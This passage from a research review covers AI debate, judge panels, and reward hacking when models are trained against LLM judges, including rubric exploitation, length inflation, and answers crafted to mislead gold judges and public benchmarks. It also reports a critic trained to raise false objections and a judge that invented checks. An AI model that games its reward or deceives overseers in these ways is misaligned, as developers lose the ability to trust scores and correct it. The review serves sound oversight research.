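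The study's title accurately describes how the judges' accuracy changed, but could mislead readers about how accurate they were. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was still right far more often than people were. The commercial models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so their accuracy could fall much further than it could rise. An overseer would need debate mainly for questions that the judge can't already answer.

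To make the starting points more comparable, the team told AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about the subject. Accuracy then started near 50%. It rose from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but barely changed for the other three commercial models. Among judges given the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

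These numbers are hard to interpret because the instructions asked the judge to answer from its assigned point of view but also to revise that view if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may have put more weight on the first instruction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether debate can correct mistakes that a model makes without being told to.

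### Critics that are better than the judge

If debate works by supplying something the judge lacks, it should help most when the critic can assess the answer better than the judge can. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) found this pattern in experiments on competitive programming and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. A proposer wrote and defended the answer, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decided for itself whether to agree. The consultancy condition had no critic.

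The team measured accuracy with macro-F1, which a judge can't raise simply by accepting everything. For the class of correct answers,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct answers accepted, $FP$ the number of wrong answers accepted and $FN$ the number of correct answers rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the corresponding one for wrong answers. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70% but its macro-F1 is only 0.41, because it gets zero on the wrong answers.

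The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
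| Claude Opus 4.6 (logic) | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It did not help in the other two, where the critic was about as good as the judge. All five critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

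The most common error was accepting a wrong answer. Judges who heard only the proposer's defence were more likely to accept the proposer's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the three successful pairings, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in the share of correct answers they rejected. Claude Opus 4.5 was partly an exception. It tended to reject correct answers when it judged without any arguments, and debate helped it mainly by correcting that tendency.

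In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues describe a program that had to construct a tree of $n$ points, in which every point except the root hangs from one other point. The sizes of all the subtrees had to add up to a given number $s$. The program treated the task as impossible only if $s$ was smaller than $n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n - 1$. This occurs when every other point hangs directly from the root, so the root's subtree has $n$ points and the remaining $n - 1$ subtrees have one each. With three points the sum must be at least 5, so the program was wrong to accept $s = 3$. The judge retraced the supplied examples and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the lower bound, the judge rederived it, tried the counterexample and changed its verdict.

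In one of the failures, a gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result when its input was zero. The judge rejected the objection with high confidence. It wrote what looked like a table of checks, which stated that the code handled zero as a special case, but the code contained no such case.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that developers should test whether the critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before relying on debate. The advice is sensible, but five pairings can't establish a general rule. Debate helped in the three most capable pairings, so general capability could explain the gains. Simpler instructions for the judge also reduced the larger Qwen pair's improvement from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

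The judges that benefited scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so an overseer who trusted the critic could have adopted its verdicts with almost the same accuracy. The judge matters more when the critic might be dishonest. The experiment did not test that case, because the critics could take whichever side they thought was right.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Dropping the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings, so a single independent critique may be able to replace a full debate with less compute. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate on the programming tasks, which suggests that independent criticism matters more than extra argument.

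In a pilot with mathematics, models often reached the correct answer through bad steps, as o3 did in the Open Proof Corpus. The judge had to vote on the answer, so a critic's valid objection to the steps could lead to the wrong verdict. Elasky and colleagues suggest having judges mark each item of a rubric instead.

### Cooperation instead of debate

Debaters who must defend fixed positions have no reason to concede a good point. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks two models to settle their disagreement together. In each of up to five turns, both models identify their main point of disagreement, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker judge reads the discussion and decides.

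This July 2026 study used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. The table averages the accuracy of two small judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, over three sets of questions and two pairs of consultants.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent explanations | 57.0% |
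| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| Always choosing the generally stronger consultant | 64.6% |

The judges chose between two answers, one of them correct, so random guessing would have given 50%. The increase from 19.6% to 49.2% is therefore no evidence that they could follow the debates. The cooperative method did better, but still slightly worse than always choosing the answer of the consultant with the better record.

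The team tested stronger judges with only one pair of consultants. For that pair, the cooperative method beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can extract useful information from a conflict, while weaker ones find it easier to verify a consensus.

But the judges seem to have verified little. When the consultants agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method thus largely leaves the decision to the consultants, which helps when the judge is poor but wastes the ability of a good one. It also fails when the consultants agree on the wrong answer. On the hardest questions, judges were right only about 38% of the time after reading discussions between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 57% after reading two independent explanations.

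Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest, and say that debate and cooperation are similarly vulnerable to dishonest ones. But cooperation seems more vulnerable. In a debate, an honest opponent keeps its position to the end, so the judge at least hears the objection. In a cooperative discussion, a dishonest model can talk its partner out of the right answer, and the judge then sees two experts who agree.

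### Questions with no agreed answer

All these experiments used questions with a known answer, but many arguments that overseers must assess are about questions on which reasonable people disagree. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) asked five models questions of this kind, such as whether it is better to have a large social circle or a few close friends. The models could answer that the matter was debatable, and they often did.

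The models gave fewer neutral responses when they had to judge two arguments, one for each side, even though the instructions allowed a tie. On controversial public questions, the share of neutral responses was 79 to 96 percentage points lower than when the same models answered directly. After a three-round debate, it was still 35 to 75 points lower. Scoring each argument separately reduced neutrality by 46 to 68 points, less than comparing the two arguments did.

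A judge may choose a winner because one argument was better, without taking a side on the question itself. But Radharapu and colleagues also found patterns that are harder to explain this way. When scientific evidence was mixed, as on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, the judges tended to choose "no". In moral dilemmas, they often favoured saving more lives.

The choice of debaters had little effect on how often a judge declared a tie. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, 62% to 65% of debates ended in a tie whichever of the five models argued, compared with 8% to 11% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team concludes that judges keep their initial stance regardless of the debaters, but a steady rate of ties does not show that a judge always favoured the same side. Even so, a developer who asks a model to judge which of two policy arguments is stronger should not treat the verdict as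 neutral just because the model avoids taking sides in conversation.

### Panels of judges

One remedy for a judge's individual errors or opinions is to use several judges. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. The benefit shrinks when the judges make the same mistakes. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the number of independent judges that the panel is worth is

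$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above 2.6.

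The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. If judges with the same individual accuracy had made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single judge reached 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel. But an overseer without an answer key doesn't know which judge is best. The average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel offered some protection against choosing a bad one.

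Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, which happened on 319 of 1,000 questions, they were wrong 29 times. Some of those 29 answers may have been reasonable readings, since the collection deliberately included many questions that divided the human annotators.

Panels of small judges did not help much either. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small language models checked answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions against a reference answer. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. When judges criticised one another's verdicts, accuracy was 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points lower than that of the strongest member alone in the cases reported. The criticism sometimes led a judge to change a correct verdict.

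In theory, a jury whose members have different weaknesses could still be harder to mislead, because a dishonest debater would need an argument that misleads most of them at once. Carro and colleagues cite work by Konstantinos Voudouris and others showing that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. Human jurors may share some weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in how one side presented its case moved people's verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average.

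Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel, including group votes that combined people's individual answers. The accuracy of these votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. These are the largest gains in the study, but much of their size comes from voting itself. Three independent people who are each right 45% of the time produce a correct majority only 43% of the time, but if each is right 60% of the time, the figure is 65%. Voting therefore exaggerates the gain when individual accuracy rises from below 50% to above it. After the debate, the simple vote was only about one point more accurate than the individuals and the weighted vote about four, and discussion among the people added nothing.

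For panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, neither voting method significantly improved accuracy, and seven judges did no better than three. These results are hard to interpret because the team had given most of the judges in half of the panels a false belief, so a vote's accuracy would start near 50% regardless of panel size. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Panels that mixed five different models did better. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas in panels of identical models it lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%. Judges in the minority were under pressure to conform. In the identical panels, minority judges who were right adopted the majority's answer more often (16.5%) than those who were wrong (8.6%). In the mixed panels, those who were right did so less often (11.1%) than those who were wrong (27.8%).

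The mixed judges also had different demographic personas in their instructions, so the different models may not be the only cause of the improvement. The team didn't test whether counting the mixed judges' votes would have worked as well as having them talk.

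## What happens when models are trained against a judge

In the debate experiments, a model was not rewarded for fooling the judge, and it argued the same way the next time. But when a developer uses the judge's score as a reward, the model learns from every high score, including undeserved ones.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method in which the model writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and the judge scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. Over hundreds of steps, this process in effect searches for answers that the judge scores too highly.

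Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for an answer $y$ as

$$J(y) = r(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

where $r$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. In a test, a bias matters only as much as the answers it favours happen to occur. In training, the model can raise its reward by writing more of those answers, and reward hacking occurs when $B$ grows while $r$ stays flat or falls.

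Suppose a judge is right about 999 of 1,000 kinds of answer but gives full marks to the other kind, which is worthless. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind, the judge is 99.9% accurate. But if the model writes the worthless kind even occasionally, training reinforces it, and the model may end up writing little else. The same judge would then be wrong about nearly all of the model's answers.

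Researchers can see this in mathematics, where they know the true answers. In *ScalePRM* (2025), two judges that scored every step of a solution gave the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps, while the model's accuracy on standard tests fell almost to zero. The model did not exploit a judge that scored only whole solutions until about training step 400. The model had learned to restructure its solutions to raise the score without solving the problems. Scoring each step gave the model more to exploit here, although it can help a person find an error.

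The collapse can also come late. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy improved a good deal, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answers to as few as 1% of the problems prevented the drop. That is an easy remedy when some answers are known, but nobody has a true answer for most policy arguments.

### Length under training

Length bias is easy to track during training because words can be counted. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports on a model trained with a reward model, a type of judge that outputs only a number. The model's answers on a public benchmark grew from 1,171 tokens (words or parts of words) to 2,343. When the experimenters rescaled the reward to discourage unnecessary length, the answers stayed about the same length, at 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8,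 a gain similar to or larger than that from ordinary training. The extra thousand or so tokens therefore did not measurably improve the benchmark score.

Another remedy is to keep updating the judge as the model changes. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens when the reward was frozen, but only from 553 to 648 when the experimenters updated it during training. The model trained with the updated reward won 84.2% of direct comparisons with the model trained with the frozen reward.

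Correcting a bias by a fixed amount is harder, because the correction can overshoot. The reward in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) favoured short answers, and training on the uncorrected reward made answers 35% shorter. A full correction made them 34% longer, and two partial corrections changed their length by −4% and +13%. Length itself did not make answers more correct, and the model was exploiting whatever dependence on length remained in the reward.

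A correction that works as intended may still shift the problem elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. With $\lambda$ set to 4 or 8, answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Part of the effect may be mechanical, because a model that has to save words may drop hedges first, but an overseer still sees more confident answers to open factual questions that are less often correct.

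Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed test set can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias to another feature or went too far. This holds even if the test set includes the true quality of every answer. A fixed set contains only answers already written, so two judges might agree on all of them but differ on short, highly confident answers that the set lacks. Training could lead a model to exactly those answers. To tell the outcomes apart, developers have to examine what the model writes after training and measure features other than the one they corrected. Of 30 published methods for correcting such biases that the team reviewed, none came with the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

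### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

Rubrics are supposed to make a judge harder to fool by replacing one vague score with many specific checks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), at the data company Scale AI, tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training models to answer medical and scientific questions. One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

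Before training, the weaker of two training judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of rubric items in medicine and 76% in science. The stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% in both. At regular intervals during training, the team counted how many of the items that the judge had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members.

| Training judge | Subject | New credits rejected by the whole panel |
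|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% early in training, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% early in training, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Even though the cheap judge had an agreement rate of 83%, about two thirds of the model's apparent progress between checks was false by the end of training in medicine. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with this weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Larger models trained against the same judge showed the same pattern.

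The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied something it should have stated, or merely mentioned the right topic. These are errors in checking an answer against the rubric, so a better judge makes fewer of them.

Even a better judge cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric. The panel compared answers from before and after training against the strong medical judge. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same three models preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not use the rubric. They found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, while under 9% depended on avoiding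 faults or being factually correct.

A rubric for the argument about closing a city centre might require the engineer's evidence, the cost to shopkeepers and the effect on nearby streets. A model could mention all three, get two of them wrong and still earn most of the points. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead.

No people compared the answers in this part of the study, so it can't show which of the panel's two verdicts was right. In the research-plan experiment by Goel and colleagues, human experts mostly preferred the model trained on rubrics. That team capped the length of the plans, which may have prevented some of the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues saw.

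Mahmoud and colleagues also tried to detect the decline without another judge. They measured how differently the model wrote when it was given the rubric and when it was not. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. It stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of when the panel's rubric scores peaked, while the weak judge's scores kept rising to the end. A developer could use this difference to decide when to stop training, but it tracks success on the rubric, so it would miss faults that the rubric ignores.

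### When the stronger judge is misled too

Mahmoud and colleagues relied on stronger judges to find the training judge's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does the same, defining reward hacking by the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family on unfamiliar tasks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) shows how such a check can fail.

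The team used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold" judge, treating its scores from 0 to 9 as a stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate it using about 164,000 of its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and reasoned before scoring. The team then trained three small models for up to 1,200 steps, using one of the smaller judges to provide the reward, and had the gold judge score the results.

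Nearly all the trained models eventually received near-maximum scores from the judge they had trained with. When that judge did not reason, the gold judge's scores rose for a while and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

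The team read more than 100 answers from a Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same kind of manipulation throughout, which the scores alone did not reveal. The answers did not do what the user had asked, and they misled the judge into accepting this as the right response. The gold judge kept accepting such answers even after the team rewrote its instructions to target the manipulation.

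The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 to compare models' answers, this Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama model, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on them. The other two base models trained with reasoning judges did not do as well on the benchmark, so this kind of training does not always produce a manipulation that transfers this well.

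Before this training, the team used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each small judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set.

| Judge used as the reward | Alpha with the gold judge | Gold judge's final scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 0.897 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned independently | 0.851 | Low |
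| 8B, reasoning learned independently | 0.860 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.859 | High, through misleading answers |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.893 | High |

All six judges would pass the usual standard of 0.80 for alpha, but their alphas don't predict the results of training models against them. Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to low scores. The 8B judge that had learned to reason independently and the 4B judge that had copied the gold judge's reasoning had almost identical alphas, but training against them produced opposite results.

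Liu and colleagues describe the reasoning judges as more effective, which is true if the aim is a high score from the gold judge. A less encouraging explanation for the high scores is that a judge copying another's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, so a manipulation that works on the copy also works on the original. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was misled as well. A developer who watched the reward, the stronger judge's scores and a public benchmark would have seen all three improve while the answers became useless. Reading a few answers would have exposed the manipulation because it was blatant, but a subtle flaw in a long technical argument would be much harder to spot that way.

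### Which weakness a model exploits first

A developer who wants to repair a judge needs to know which of its weaknesses matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that testing the judge alone cannot show this, because a model can learn to exploit a weakness only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that the judge wrongly accepts.

They therefore define a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the model produces it, $p$, times the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it, $f$. Multiplying by the number of responses per training step, $N$, gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step:

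$$E = N\,p\,f$$

Suppose a model writes 256 responses per step and produces pattern A in 2% of them. If the judge accepts A half the time, 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.56 responses with A are rewarded per step. The model produces pattern B in only 0.5% of responses, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, which gives 1.15 rewarded responses per step. A test of the judge alone would rank B as the worse weakness, even though A is rewarded more than twice as often in training. In the team's main runs, the patterns that took over had been rewarded at least 234 times beforehand. At a constant rate, A would reach that number after about 91 steps and B after about 203.

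To test the idea, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. They studied 14 known patterns of response that contain no real mathematical work. The model learned to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest production rate in only two.

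Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 pattern families, far too few for exploitation to start within 300 steps. So the team seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the model on examples of them, which made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. They chose the amount of each pattern independently of the judge's weaknesses, which guaranteed that production rates would affect the outcome. In six further runs, they seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data, and exposure again predicted the winner every time.

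The results also show that a judge's overall accuracy is a poor predictor of how safe it is to use as a reward. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with the model it had been fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one run for the original.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO rewards an answer according to how its score compares with the others in its group. If the judge accepts only one answer out of eight, that answer gets a boost of about 2.5 on GRPO's scale, whereas if it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. Honest attempts mostly fail on hard problems, so a trick that the judge accepts gets a much larger boost there. This is worrying for oversight because developers would rely on a judge most for problems that are hard for the model and that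 nobody can check.

Exposure predicts only the *first* weakness that a model exploits. Once most of the model's answers use pattern A, another answer with A no longer stands out. If the model still writes pattern B occasionally, B becomes more common because the judge accepts it more often than A. In several runs, a second pattern overtook the first this way, in one case only ten steps later. The model also switched patterns when the team had the judge reject the dominant one in two of the runs, after a delay of 10 to 20 steps.

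These results come from one small model and from patterns that researchers already knew about. Most of the judges were small too. The newest judge used in training, with 35 billion parameters, wrongly accepted essentially one of the 14 patterns. An even newer judge accepted so few that the team did not train against it. Larger models may find weaknesses that nobody has listed, and exposure can't be calculated for those.

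Wang and colleagues studied the same question by planting biases in a judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as a specific format or explicit self-praise, and tracked the score with and without the bonus. Models exploited the planted bias in six of eight settings, starting between training steps 68 and 478. Models began exploiting a bias sooner when its feature tended to appear in good answers, probably because rewarding those answers also reinforced the feature. If so, the most dangerous biases in a judge of reasoning may be those towards features that usually accompany good reasoning, such as careful structure.

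On a medical benchmark, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### Training with an opponent

Debate might help here because the critic changes along with the model. If the model finds a way to manipulate the judge, the critic is rewarded for exposing it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training debaters made judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt by others had failed. They used reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers and often made a debater defend the wrong one.

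*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested debate as a defence against reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). One model played two roles under different instructions. As Alice, it wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and as Bob, it argued against that solution. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against her. The comparison condition had no Bob.

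The team measured how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{A\,R\,C\,W}}$$

As in macro-F1, $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $FN$ is the number of correct answers it rejects. $TN$ is the number of wrong answers it rejects. $A$ and $R$ are the total numbers of accepted and rejected answers, and $C$ and $W$ are the totals of correct and wrong answers. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

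Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones, giving it an MCC of 0.73. If training then teaches the model to make wrong answers more convincing, the judge might accept 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The model still gets only 75 answers right, but it appears to have improved because the judge's acceptance rate has risen from 75% to 94%. The judge's MCC has fallen to 0.34.

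Without Bob, the judge's MCC declined steadily, and Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising. One kind of manipulation appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob, the MCC stayed stable much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
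|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. That figure is rough because it combines three runs without debate, four debate runs with somewhat different settings, and a single run with the true answers. The stability after the peak is the more useful result, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't tell when to stop training.

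Debate needed a word limit to work. In early experiments without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer, exploited the judge's preference for length and won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy also collapsed in these runs, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's own account of the study. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they could also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. The team expects models trained through debate to hack the judge unless someone restricts them.

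Bob did not become honest either. The standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training he rarely did, because he got more reward when the judge ruled against Alice. When the team trained a critic on the true answers instead, it learned to recognise correct solutions but was slow to learn to convince the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate fails when a judge doesn't check the critic's claims.

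Two other ways of helping the judge did worse than having no critic. When the judge chose between two solutions, Alice learned to exploit it faster. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. When the judge was deliberately weakened so that it could not reason before voting, letting Alice reply to Bob kept its verdicts more accurate and almost made up for the weakness.

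This study is importantly limited as evidence on whether judges can assess *reasoning*, because the judge ruled on Alice's final answer and the team measured accuracy by that answer too. Training could therefore still reinforce invalid proofs that reach the right answer. Even when Bob found a real error, the judge had to work out the correct answer itself, since a flawed step doesn't show whether the final answer is wrong.

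In a smaller experiment, *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic. But in the longer form of debate, in which the critic spoke last, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 steps. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. With a stronger judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

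The proposer could keep improving while the judge got worse because this kind of training depends on whether right answers score higher than wrong ones to the same problem. A judge that accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones rejects most good work, but a right answer still receives five times as much reward on average. Such a judge could be a usable reward for the proposer but useless to an overseer who has to decide whether to accept a particular answer.

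Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies partly to the tasks, since the model that Wells and colleagues trained could solve most of its problems before training. The critics in the smaller study could also write several times as much as DeepMind's word limits allowed. Wells and colleagues ran each condition only once and put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic.

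The two teams also judge the critic's behaviour differently. Wells and colleagues attribute its spurious objections to a flaw in the rules of the debate, which give the critic the last word and no reason to be honest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, because developers would discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answers. They worry, though, that the restrictions on Bob might let subtle flaws through. An overseer who wanted to use the critic's objections to find flaws in an argument could not accept false objections so readily.

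It is also unclear whether the critic has to be trained. DeepMind's early runs with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic, which suggests that the critic must improve along with the model. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions to each problem and keeping the one the judge rated highest. Without a critic, this selection made the solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the best critiques as well brought only small further gains, which could have been due to chance. The experiment used just ten programming problems, and selecting from 20 attempts puts much less pressure on a judge than hundreds of training steps do.

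## Automatic graders in actual use: exams, peer review and model training

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what the judge read and usually knew what it ought to conclude. Graders in actual use score exam candidates and authors who want high scores, and AI models trained to get them, which can expose weaknesses that no experimenter thought to test. But real use is hard to control. Nobody knows what grade an exam essay deserves, people choose whether to answer a survey, and several things often change at once.

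### Automated essay scoring

Automatic grading has been used longest in exams. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit organisation, runs the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. Around 2000, candidates taking the GRE's writing section wrote one essay arguing for their own view on an issue and another assessing the reasoning in a given argument. ETS was developing a program called e-rater to score such essays from 0 to 6.

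E-rater is much simpler than a language model. It extracts 50 to 60 features from an essay and uses the 8 to 12 that best predict the scores people gave to earlier essays. The features include sentence structure, phrases such as "in conclusion" that signal the stages of an argument, and vocabulary typical of good answers to the same question. A candidate who misses the real flaw in an argument can still score well on all these features.

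*Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) tested e-rater for ETS. Two trained readers gave an essay the same score 68% of the time and came within one point of each other 99% of the time. For e-rater and one reader, the figures were 48% and 94%. Two raters guessing evenly across the scale would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. Correcting the exact-match rates for chance gives a kappa of about 0.61 for two readers and 0.37 for e-rater and a reader. Both kappas are probably a little too high, because real scores cluster in the middle of the scale.

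Powers and colleagues considered agreement only an indirect test of validity, so they looked at how well the scores correlated with evidence from outside the exam, for 721 to 890 students depending on the measure. Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, also argues that agreement is insufficient evidence of validity (*Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*).

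| Outside measure | Two readers | One reader | E-rater | One reader and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, marked by trained essay readers | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| The same coursework, marked by professors | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Average grade in writing courses | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Students' comparison of themselves with peers | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Writing achievements, such as publications | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

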